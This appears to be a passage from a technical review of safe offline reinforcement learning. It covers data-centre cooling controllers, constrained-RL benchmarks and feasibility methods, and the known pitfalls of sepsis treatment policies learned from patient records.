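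The training objective resembles TD3+BC's, with an added term that favours actions consistent with a physical symmetry. One model predicts how the room changes forwards in time, another predicts how it changes backwards, and the term penalises actions for which the two predictions don't cancel out. Zhan and colleagues credit this term with better behaviour outside the data but, like TD3+BC's own terms, it is averaged only over recorded states.

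A production data centre can't risk overheating, so Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small test system of 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. CQL used less energy than some alternatives but performed "poorly in terms of thermal safety", while their own method had no violations. The comparison was short and the researchers were promoting a competing method, but the result contradicts the idea that conservative value estimates make a controller cautious about heat. CQL lowers the value of rare actions, so it may not discourage weak cooling if that is common in the records.

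### Filters and a way back to the ordinary controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller with many more explicit protections. Researchers at DeepMind and Google tested it with engineers at Trane, a cooling company, on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It alternated days with the existing rule-based controller for three months at each site, and saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and about 13 per cent at the other.

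Every five minutes, the system generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed rules about permissible actions. Ten neural networks then predict each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 limited quantities, such as water temperature. For a quantity with an upper limit, a combination remains available only if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread among the networks, and $u$ is the limit. The weight $\alpha$ was 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A setting with a prediction of 44 and a spread of 0.5 passes, but one with a prediction of 43.5 and a spread of 2 fails, because 45.5 exceeds the limit. The system usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest energy use, again adding the spread as a penalty.

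MOReL uses disagreement between networks only during training, but this controller checks for it at every decision. The check can make the controller more careful in an unfamiliar state if the networks disagree there, but they may not. An early model ignored its action inputs almost entirely, because the rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout the log. Networks that all ignore a pump setting will agree about its effect and can all be wrong. Luo and colleagues had to choose the inputs by hand and build tests based on engineers' knowledge of the plant.

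The rule-based controller took over if no combination passed the filters or if the learned controller exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount. People on either side could switch the learned controller off at any time. An operator then had to turn it back on by hand. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it. Engineers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers, the large machines that cool the water, because switching them had effects that were hard to predict.

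Most of this protection would work with any learned policy, regardless of its training. The filters depend on learned predictions, but the fixed rules and the human switch don't. Luo and colleagues couldn't test the system with individual parts removed, because the plants and the weather kept changing, so the experiments can't show how much each protection contributed. The design suggests that they relied on conservative training for only part of the safety.

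The system was not purely offline either. It retrained every day on new data and deliberately tried less certain actions in 5 per cent of its decisions, about 14 a day, after applying the same filters. The researchers eventually trained only on data from their own controller, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based one, because the older data didn't vary enough to show what some of the actions did.

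Returning a chiller plant to ordinary control works partly because the plant rarely needs a new decision within seconds. A walking robot that detects an unfamiliar posture halfway through a fall has much less time, and may have no other controller that can stop the fall.

### What published deployments leave out

A record without safety violations may reflect luck or frequent intervention. If hours are independent, 2,000 hours without a violation are still compatible with a rate of one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year. There is less evidence for full control. In the energy results reported by Zhan and colleagues, the main runs in which the learned policy controlled every unit lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other. These runs took place in autumn and the comparison runs with the ordinary controllers took place in May, so seasonal differences may also have affected the savings.

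Luo and colleagues describe their safeguards in unusual detail but don't report how often control returned to the rule-based system. That count would help show whether the policy rarely needed the fallback or needed it every day. They report that the learned controller kept within its limits about as often as the rule-based one, and that both sometimes exceeded them. They also excluded the two hours after each change of control from the energy comparison, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. This is reasonable for measuring energy, but those hours are also when a policy must handle conditions that another controller created.

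Public accounts favour projects that worked well enough to announce. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted Google's well-known claim of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy because it was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Luo and colleagues' evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source.

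Developers of rival systems have the opposite incentive. In Penn State's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*, one developer says existing AI options for shifting cooling loads "cannot effectively react to unfamiliar situations". A deliberate test could provide better evidence than either side's announcements. Researchers could block a fan or raise the server load beyond the recorded range on a small system like Zhan and colleagues', then record the temperatures and every intervention, first with the safeguards on and then off.

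## Safety limits broken by policies trained offline

The engineers at the Chinese data centre knew in advance which air temperatures were dangerous, and Zhan and colleagues put that knowledge into the reward. Constrained offline reinforcement learning instead puts such knowledge into a separate cost. Each row of the log holds both a reward and a cost, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its total cost under a limit.

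Many of the trained policies exceed their safety limits in the same environment that produced their data. They do so even though caution should be relatively easy to learn in this setting, because the designers have defined harm and the log usually contains examples of it.

### Average limits and limits in every state

The cost $c_t$ is zero at most steps and positive when something goes wrong, such as the walking robot entering a forbidden area. The usual problem is

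$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the limit. The expectation is an average over runs, so it can hide rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 10, and a policy incurs a cost of 5 in nineteen runs out of twenty and 100 in the other. Its average is 9.75, which meets the limit. A policy with a cost of 10.5 in every run fails, although its worst run is far less harmful. Testing may not reveal the bad run either, since 20 test runs have a 36 per cent chance of missing it.

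Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, argue that average limits are unacceptable where safety is critical. They require the policy to satisfy

$$h(s_t)\le 0\quad\text{for every }t$$

where $h(s)$ is positive if state $s$ breaks the safety rule. Under this stricter requirement, the policy with the average of 9.75 fails in every run, because even a cost of 5 means that it broke the rule.

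Both requirements apply to whatever states the policy visits, including unfamiliar ones. But offline training can only estimate future costs from the log, so a policy may break the requirements even when its estimated costs meet them.

### Costs need the opposite bias

A pessimistic estimate is low for rewards but high for costs. Suppose two networks estimate the future cost of an unrecorded torque at 4 and 12, and the limit is 10. Using the lower estimate, as TD3+BC does for rewards, would allow the torque, while using the higher one would rule it out. Applying CQL's penalty to costs unchanged would also be a mistake, because it would lower the estimated costs of unrecorded actions.

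Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that reversing the signs in CQL isn't enough. The reversed penalty would raise the estimated cost of whatever the policy chooses, including recorded actions that are safe.

A common alternative adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to an ordinary offline method. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and training raises $\lambda$ while the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Xu and colleagues point out that when half the log comes from an unsafe controller, staying close to the log means copying some unsafe actions, so the policy may be unable to satisfy both the behaviour constraint and the cost limit. Removing the unsafe runs also removes the high rewards they contain.

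Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that training the multiplier and the policy against each other is unstable and can end in oscillation or a policy that earns almost no reward. Their method, O3SRL, chooses the multiplier from a few fixed values and briefly trains the policy with an ordinary offline method after each choice. They report that it reliably keeps to tight limits on standard tasks, even with only two values.

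### Broken limits in the training environment

The standard tasks come from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023). Their benchmark, DSRL, contains over 75,000 recorded runs of 38 tasks in three simulators: Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. They made the data by training safe online methods under many cost limits, so the logs mix careful and reckless behaviour.

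The table covers the 29 tasks in the first two simulators. It shows each policy's total cost divided by its limit, so any result above 1 is a violation. Each figure is an average over three limits, three training seeds and 20 test runs. CDT is a transformer that predicts actions from earlier steps and a desired reward and cost. CPQ is the method of Xu and colleagues, and COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to favour rewarding behaviour within the limit.

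| Method | Tasks over the limit, of 29 | Average cost, Safety Gymnasium | Average cost, Bullet Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying safe runs only | 6 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| CDT | 15 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| CPQ | 18 | 2.79 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 21 | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| Copying all runs | 22 | 3.03 | 3.36 |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 22 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| BEAR with a multiplier | 24 | 2.70 | 3.80 |

These policies ran in the environments that produced their training data, with no pushes or changed dynamics. BCQ and BEAR are conservative methods, and here each also had an explicit cost limit, but they broke that limit on about as many tasks as a policy trained to copy every logged run, safe or unsafe.

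Copying only the safe runs worked best, though it earned less reward than copying everything. Liu and colleagues write in an appendix that this method kept costs below the limit on all tasks, but their results include exceptions, such as a cost of 3.38 times the limit on one of the circling tasks. A policy that copied the safe runs perfectly would stay within the limit, so the excess probably comes from small errors that took the policy into states the safe runs never reached.

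Longer runs give such errors more time to build up. The circling tasks in Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym are defined almost identically, but runs in Safety Gymnasium are longer and use shorter simulation steps. Several methods that stayed within their limits in Bullet Safety Gym exceeded them in Safety Gymnasium, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the longer runs.

They also explain that methods based on Q-values did badly here because a cost limit makes the absolute value of an estimate matter. In ordinary offline learning, a small error in the Q-values rarely matters, because the best action often still ranks first. But if the limit is 10 and the network estimates an action's future cost as 9 when it is really 11, the action is allowed. An error in the other direction forbids a harmless action, and the policy may end up doing very little. In MetaDrive, CPQ's average cost was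 only 0.06 of the limit, but its reward was slightly below that of the worst recorded run, so its car probably hardly drove.

Costs generally rose with less training data, especially for BCQ and CPQ. In another test, Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward to imitate errors in the records. This sharply raised CPQ's costs in Safety Gymnasium.

### Treating unrecorded actions as unsafe

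CPQ, short for constraints penalised Q-learning, applies pessimism to costs directly. It trains one Q-function for reward, $Q_r$, and another for cost, $Q_c$. The cost function minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

The squared error is the usual Bellman error, applied to costs. The distribution $\nu$ produces unrecorded actions, and the minus sign raises their estimated costs, ideally above the limit. CPQ finds these actions by training a generative model on the log and marking an action as unrecorded when the model's internal code for it is far from the usual range.

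The reward function then counts only actions whose estimated cost is within the limit:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb 1\big(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the next state, the policy is equally likely to choose an action worth 20 with an estimated cost of 6 or one worth 40 with an estimated cost of 14. With a limit of 10, the second action counts as zero, and the average falls from 30 to 10. The policy therefore learns to avoid, at earlier steps, states where it tends to choose actions over the limit. This works because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If the allowed actions were worth −20, a value of zero would make the forbidden action look better than them.

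They prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated cost of every unrecorded action at a recorded state reaches the limit. As in CQL's theorems, "unrecorded" here means rare in the log, not absent from it. They also prove that the policy's estimated cost stays within the limit at recorded states, but the true cost can still exceed the limit if the estimate is too low. Neither theorem covers other states. They write that "we do not care about out-of-distribution states" because training draws its states from the log.

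The original tests of CPQ used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with motor torque as the cost. Half of each log came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ kept within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ and BEAR with multipliers. It did much worse on DSRL's wider range of tasks. On one task where a simulated car must press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. The original tests may have been unusually easy because the logs contained many runs from a policy trained for the same limit that CPQ had to meet.

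### Feasible and infeasible states

A state can break no safety limit yet make a later violation unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If a wall is 20 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates whether a state is beyond rescue in this sense. It uses a quantity from control theory:

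$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\ \max_t\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

The maximum is the worst violation in a run that starts from $s$, and the minimum is over policies, so $V_h^*(s)$ is the worst violation under the safest policy. If it is zero or below, some policy can stay safe from $s$ onward, and the state is feasible. Otherwise it is infeasible.

To learn this from a log, FISOR moves each estimate towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

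FISOR propagates information about later violations back to earlier states, as a Bellman backup does with rewards. It estimates the best available action from recorded actions only, much as IQL does.

The policy then has a different aim in each kind of state. FISOR copies recorded actions with the weight

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{\alpha_1A_r(s,a)}\;\mathbb 1\big(Q_h(s,a)\le 0\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)\le 0\\[2pt]e^{-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)}&\text{if }V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

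Here $Q_h$ is the worst violation after a given action. $A_r$ measures how much an action raises the expected reward above the state's value, and $A_h$ does the same for the worst violation. In feasible states, the policy seeks reward among actions that keep it safe, while in infeasible states it ignores reward and tries to limit the violation. For the car, this means braking hard even though it will still hit the wall. This is close to the third meaning of caution, limiting the worst-case harm.

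When Zheng and colleagues removed the separate training objective for infeasible states, the policy exceeded its safety limit on five of six tasks with simulated cars. On one of them, the cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit. So the policies evidently do reach infeasible states in ordinary runs, and training them for those states helps a good deal.

Zheng and colleagues' main comparison used 26 DSRL tasks with tighter limits of 5 or 10. FISOR stayed within the limit on all of them, while CPQ exceeded it on 13 and BCQ with a multiplier exceeded it on all 26. They call this a guarantee of safety, but FISOR's average cost was above zero on 19 tasks, so it didn't meet the method's requirement of no violations. On one task, the average cost was about 9 units per run. FISOR also tends to earn less reward. In Bullet Safety Gym, its average reward was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for a policy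 that copied all runs and broke the limits by a wide margin.

Infeasible states can be familiar, and FISOR can learn what to do in them only if the log contains them. In a state that the log lacks, the network has to extrapolate to determine which of the two aims applies. If the car's log includes speeds only up to 15 metres per second, nothing in training ensures that the network will classify a faster approach to the wall as infeasible. It could classify the car as safe, and the policy would then continue to maximize reward.

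### Feasibility methods in 2025 and 2026

FASP goes further and adds unfamiliar states to training. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, score each recorded state and action by the highest discounted cost over the next $H$ steps:

$$\mathcal F(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A generative model then produces altered copies of recorded states and actions. A classifier picks out the copies that are unsafe or unlike the data, and training lowers their estimated rewards and raises their estimated costs.

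The score relies on Tao and colleagues' assumption that once a violation is unavoidable, it occurs within a fixed number of steps, $H$, whatever the policy does. If $H$ is 10 but a chemical tank takes 30 steps to overheat after its cooling fails, the early part of the failure will look safe.

The FASP paper claims that its method generalises well to unfamiliar states. Its main evidence is FASP's performance on DSRL, but ordinary DSRL runs test that claim only indirectly. Like PessORL's penalty, FASP's penalty may keep a policy away from unfamiliar states without identifying which action does the least harm there.

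FOCAL, by Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states. It trains two networks to estimate the worst violation and uses the higher estimate, while for reward it uses the lower of two. The policy is a generative model that turns random numbers into actions, and FOCAL adjusts the spread of those numbers at every step:

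$$\sigma(s)=\text{clip}\big(-V_h(s),\,\sigma_{\min},\,1\big)$$

The clip keeps the spread between a small minimum, $\sigma_{\min}$, and 1. In a state that looks entirely safe, $V_h$ is −1 and the spread is 1, so the policy generates varied candidate actions. If $V_h$ rises to −0.3, the spread falls to 0.3 and the candidates are closer to typical recorded actions. FOCAL then filters them using its estimates of reward and violation. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on all the DSRL tasks they evaluated.

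This adjustment makes the deployed policy more conservative as it nears danger, which standard conservative training doesn't do. But it depends entirely on $V_h$, so if the network wrongly returns −1 for an unfamiliar state, FOCAL will use its widest spread there. Also, the most typical recorded action near a hazard isn't necessarily the safest.

The discount factor can also hide distant violations. FOCAL follows FISOR in setting $h$ to −1 in states without a cost and to 25 in states with one. If a violation is certain in $n$ steps, the update gives $V_h=26\gamma^n-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_h$ is about 22.5 at a distance of 10 steps but falls below zero beyond 324 steps, so training would classify the state as feasible even though a violation is certain. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 increases the distance at which a violation can be detected.

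### A cost limit that changes after training

Operators may need to tighten a limit once a policy is in use. A crop-spraying drone, for example, might have a smaller battery on some days. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues handle this in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with CAPS, which trains several policies from one log. One maximises reward, another minimises cost, and any others balance the two differently.

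At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps those for which

$$Q_c(s_t,a)+\text{cost so far}\le\kappa$$

and carries out the one with the highest estimated reward. Suppose the limit is 10 and the drone has already used 6. Three proposals have estimated future costs of 1, 3 and 7 and reward values of 20, 35 and 50. The last would bring the total to 13, so CAPS picks the action worth 35. If the operator now cuts the limit to 6, no proposal passes, and CAPS takes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

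A version built on IQL stayed within its limits on 34 of DSRL's 38 tasks and earned the highest reward of the methods compared on 18 of those. Chemingui and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but for simplicity they assume an exact cost Q-function, which is least plausible in an unfamiliar state.

CAPS can switch to the cost-minimising policy at any step as a kind of fallback, but it does so only when the predicted cost is high. If the Q-function underestimates the cost of an action in an unfamiliar state, CAPS will allow the action.

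*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents QPT, a method that also lets operators change the safety limit without retraining. QPT trains a transformer on recorded sequences and uses reward and cost Q-functions to favour high returns with few violations. The researchers report that it consistently outperformed strong competitors on the 38 DSRL tasks. Their theoretical analysis covers almost deterministic environments, so it offers little guidance where a slippery floor or a gust of wind can change the result of an action.

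### Correcting actions at run time

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its actions just before the plant carries them out. They argue that methods such as CQL and IQL reduce the risk of bad actions but cannot correct one during use.

The test case is a simulated chemical reactor that makes polymers and gives off heat. The three tasks are starting the reactor, switching to a higher grade of product, and switching to a lower one. The data came from proportional-integral controllers, a standard industrial type, with randomly varied settings. Policies trained by copying the data or with IQL had trouble holding the reactor at its target and settled slightly away from it.

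The correction uses a neural network that estimates a cost $C(s,a)$ for each state and action. Its structure makes the cost convex in the action, so for any given state the surface is shaped like a bowl. The correction moves the action downhill, in its simplest form by

$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a C(s,a)$$

Suppose the policy opens a cooling valve to 30 per cent, the estimated cost is $(a-40)^2$, where $a$ is the valve opening in per cent, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. One gradient step moves the valve to 32 per cent, and repeated steps approach 40. If the cost surface is convex, small enough steps can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

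Durkin and colleagues report that offline policies with this correction could outperform the traditional controllers and remained stable in all three tasks. The idea for the correction comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system will settle, but the researchers didn't train the network to satisfy the conditions for such a proof.

Convexity doesn't ensure that the minimum is at the right action. If the reactor is hotter than at any time in the log, the network may place the minimum at a valve opening of 20 per cent instead of 80, and the correction will then steadily close the valve. Park and colleagues' OPEX adjustment has the same weakness. A convex surface also can't represent two good actions with a bad one between them, which matters more for steering round an obstacle than for opening a valve.

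### No tests in unfamiliar states

These nine studies all run their main tests in the simulated environments that supplied their data. None of their main results comes from a test in deliberately withheld states. Some methods have therefore shown that they can stay within their safety limits under familiar conditions, which many earlier methods couldn't do.

A few experiments come close to testing caution in unfamiliar states. In a small navigation task, Zheng and colleagues started FISOR in infeasible positions, and the agent left the hazardous area before heading for its goal. This tests recovery from danger, but the training data may well have covered such situations. Xu and colleagues describe their test runs as separate from the training distribution, but they used the same three robots and mention no changed conditions. Liu and colleagues say a benchmark should also measure robustness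 to unseen samples, but their filters remove or relabel whole training runs according to total reward and cost rather than withholding particular states. They leave environmental changes to future work.

With little extra work, DSRL could support a direct test of whether policies act cautiously in unfamiliar states. Researchers could remove every recorded state in one area of a Safety Gymnasium arena, train policies on the remaining data, start them in that area, and count each run's safety violations separately. This would show how much harm a policy did while leaving that area, whereas the maze tests of SCAS and PessORL measured progress towards a goal.

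## Sepsis treatment policies and rarely seen patients

Hospital studies train a policy on some patients' records and use other records to estimate how it would have performed, because researchers can't let an untested policy treat unusual patients just to see whether it harms them. These estimates are least reliable for rare patients and rare treatments, where caution matters most.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors traditionally give intravenous fluids to raise the mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and add vasopressors, which constrict the blood vessels, if fluids aren't enough. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, over 40 per cent of patients who reach this stage, called septic shock, die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the balance between the two treatments. Because of that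 disagreement, the records contain many different treatments for similar patients, which a learning method can compare.

### From patient records to 750 states

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of records from each admission into four-hour blocks and summarised each block with 48 variables, such as heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar values into 750 states.

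The action in each block is the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Each has five levels, including none, which gives 25 combinations. The only reward comes at the end and is 100 if the patient survives or −100 if they die.

With so few states and actions, the researchers didn't need a neural network. They counted what happened after each treatment:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{times }s'\text{ followed treatment }a\text{ in state }s}{\text{times clinicians gave }a\text{ in state }s}$$

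If clinicians gave a dose 40 times in some state and the patient moved to state 517 in 12 of those cases, the estimated probability of that move is 0.3. The researchers then calculated the policy with the highest expected return under these probabilities.

One sepsis study dropped transitions that appeared fewer than five times to keep the policy away from rare treatments. This strict behaviour constraint has the same purpose as the softer ones in BCQ and TD3+BC. The policy can't choose a dose that no clinician gave in that state, however promising it looks.

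The AI Clinician has no similar rule for rare patients. When the researchers applied it to new records, they assigned each block to the state with the nearest centre, however far away it was. Suppose a patient's mean pressure is 35 mmHg and the closest group has pressures around 50. The system recommends that group's dose. Because the clustering assigns every unfamiliar patient to a familiar state before the policy selects a dose, a constraint on actions applies to that patient just as it does to typical members of the group.

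### Five similar patients who all survived

A minimum of five examples is a weak safeguard. Suppose that in one state, clinicians gave a standard dose to 200 patients, of whom 170 survived, and an unusual dose to five patients, all of whom survived. The observed survival rates are 85 and 100 per cent, so a policy based on these averages would pick the unusual dose.

Five survivors are compatible with a much lower survival rate. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 100 per cent. The lower end is the rate $p$ at which five survivals out of five would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

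$$p^5=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.48$$

For the standard dose, the same method gives 79 to 90 per cent. The unusual dose could therefore be much worse, but a policy that outputs only the recommended dose does not show this.

Choosing the best of many doses makes the problem worse. If an unusual dose has a true survival rate of 70 per cent, five patients given it will all survive about 17 per cent of the time. With ten such doses, each given to five patients, there is an 84 per cent chance that all five survive on at least one of them. The policy will then choose a dose whose patients survived by chance over a standard one that is actually better.

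Pessimistic methods work well in this example. A method that ranks doses by the lower end of the interval picks the standard dose, at 79 per cent, over the unusual one, at 48. CQL would also favour the standard dose, because the unusual one makes up only 2.4 per cent of the rows and so receives a large penalty.

Pessimism helps less when the type of patient is rare than when only the dose is. Suppose a state contains only ten patients, and clinicians gave each of two doses to five of them. CQL's penalty depends on each dose's share of the records in that state, which is half here and would still be half if 10,000 patients were split evenly. A penalty based on counts, like PEVI's, is larger for ten patients than for 10,000, but it lowers the values of both doses equally. Under either penalty, the policy still picks the dose with the higher estimated value, which may be higher only by chance,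 and it has no way to indicate that the estimate is based on few patients.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. It concludes that the system doesn't suggest decisions that were "nearly never taken in real life". But in the other 237 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5 per cent of the time. Whether that is enough evidence depends on how many patients were in each state, which the percentages don't show.

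### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

A policy trained without any constraint can learn to withhold treatment from the patients who most need it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used a standard method to train policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very severe organ failure.

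Nearly all the severely ill patients in the log had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The log had no examples of such patients left untreated. The method therefore estimated that something clinicians rarely or never did might be better than treatments with known bad outcomes. Conservative training is meant to prevent this error, and a minimum count or a CQL penalty should make this particular recommendation much less likely.

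Other implausible recommendations came from how the researchers set up the problem. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only recommend for or against putting patients on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians used it. The policy had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the policy could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

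The definition of a state had an even larger effect. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, and agreement fell to 14 per cent with 200 groups. At most one of two conflicting doses can be the best, so much of this advice must depend on arbitrary details of the clustering. A penalty on rare doses can't correct this, because the clustering determines which patients count as similar and therefore which doses count as rare.

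In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) built their own version of the AI Clinician and plotted its advice for one patient whose mean blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period. For a significant part of that time, the policy recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that Jeter and colleagues used a different model, with one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also call the patient a "cherry-picked" example and point out that the clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for over ten hours with little increase in the vasopressor dose, which suggests unusual circumstances. These are good reasons not to attribute the advice to the original AI Clinician. Still, a similar model gave advice that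 looks dangerous, and its high estimated value did not indicate the danger.

### Severity hidden inside a state

Even with plentiful data, training can produce a flawed policy if doctors based their decisions on information missing from the state. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful when it helps, a problem statisticians call confounding by severity.

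In this invented example, a single state contains 100 less ill and 100 more ill patients. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but the difference doesn't show in the recorded variables. A high vasopressor dose lowers the death rate in both groups.

| Patients | Deaths with the high dose | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| More ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
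| Everyone in the state | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The policy has access only to the last row, so it learns to withhold the high dose. If doctors withheld it from all 200 patients, 30 per cent would die, compared with 22.5 per cent if all 200 received it.

Conservative training doesn't correct this mistake, because both choices are equally common and CQL penalises them equally. The policy stays within the support of its data and still gives harmful advice. More records would only make the estimates of 33 and 18 per cent more precise.

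Adding variables to the state can help if the hospital recorded what the doctors noticed. But each finer state contains fewer patients, which brings back the problem of small numbers. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, so researchers need clinicians to judge whether something important is missing.

Very ill patients who received no vasopressors are also rare in the log, and they are probably untypical. Their doctors may have expected a quick recovery or decided that further treatment was futile. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients in the latter group because treatment decisions for them no longer aimed at survival.

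### Estimates based on the patients who match

Estimating a new policy's results from old records is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy advises. In its weighted form, patient $i$ gets the weight $w_i$, and the estimated value of the policy is a weighted average of the patients' returns $R_i$:

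$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\qquad\qquad\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The product runs over all of a patient's blocks, so if the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each block, a single disagreement with the doctor makes the patient's weight zero. Few patients keep a nonzero weight even when doctors often agree with the policy. If doctors follow its advice 60 per cent of the time, independently in each block, only about 0.13 per cent of patients match in all 13 blocks.

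Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study, on average only 25 had a weight above zero for the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common choice gave only 167 patients a weight above zero. The estimates for the learned policy therefore provide very little information about patients with long and complicated illnesses.

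Rare advice makes the weights uneven as well. Suppose 100 patients each have a weight of 1, while another twice received a recommended dose that doctors chose only 5 per cent of the time. That patient's weight is $(1/0.05)^2=400$, so the outcome of this one case determines 80 per cent of the estimate. A common measure of how many patients really contribute is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{500^2}{100+400^2}\approx1.6$$

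The 101 patients provide about as much information as one or two equally weighted patients. If no doctor ever gave the recommended dose in a given state, the records contain no outcome to weight.

The same method can make obviously bad policies look good. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform the learned policy and the doctors. The only patients whose care matched this policy had needed neither treatment and were healthier to begin with.

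Jeter and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs beat the doctors' treatment in most versions of the model. They argue that the bias also favours the AI Clinician, because a policy that differs from the doctors' treatment in the hardest cases isn't penalised when those patients die. Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-drug policy but reject it for their own. They write that if healthy patients dominated its estimate, the system would mainly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This shows that the AI Clinician doesn't simply withhold drugs, but its estimate could still be too high. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge that where the two policies differ, "little inference can be drawn" about either.

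The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of zero by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended treatment 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent is spread evenly, a single treatment that differs from the recommendation still makes a patient's weight 2,376 times smaller than an equally common treatment that matches it would. Nearly all the weight therefore stays with patients whose treatment matched the recommendations.

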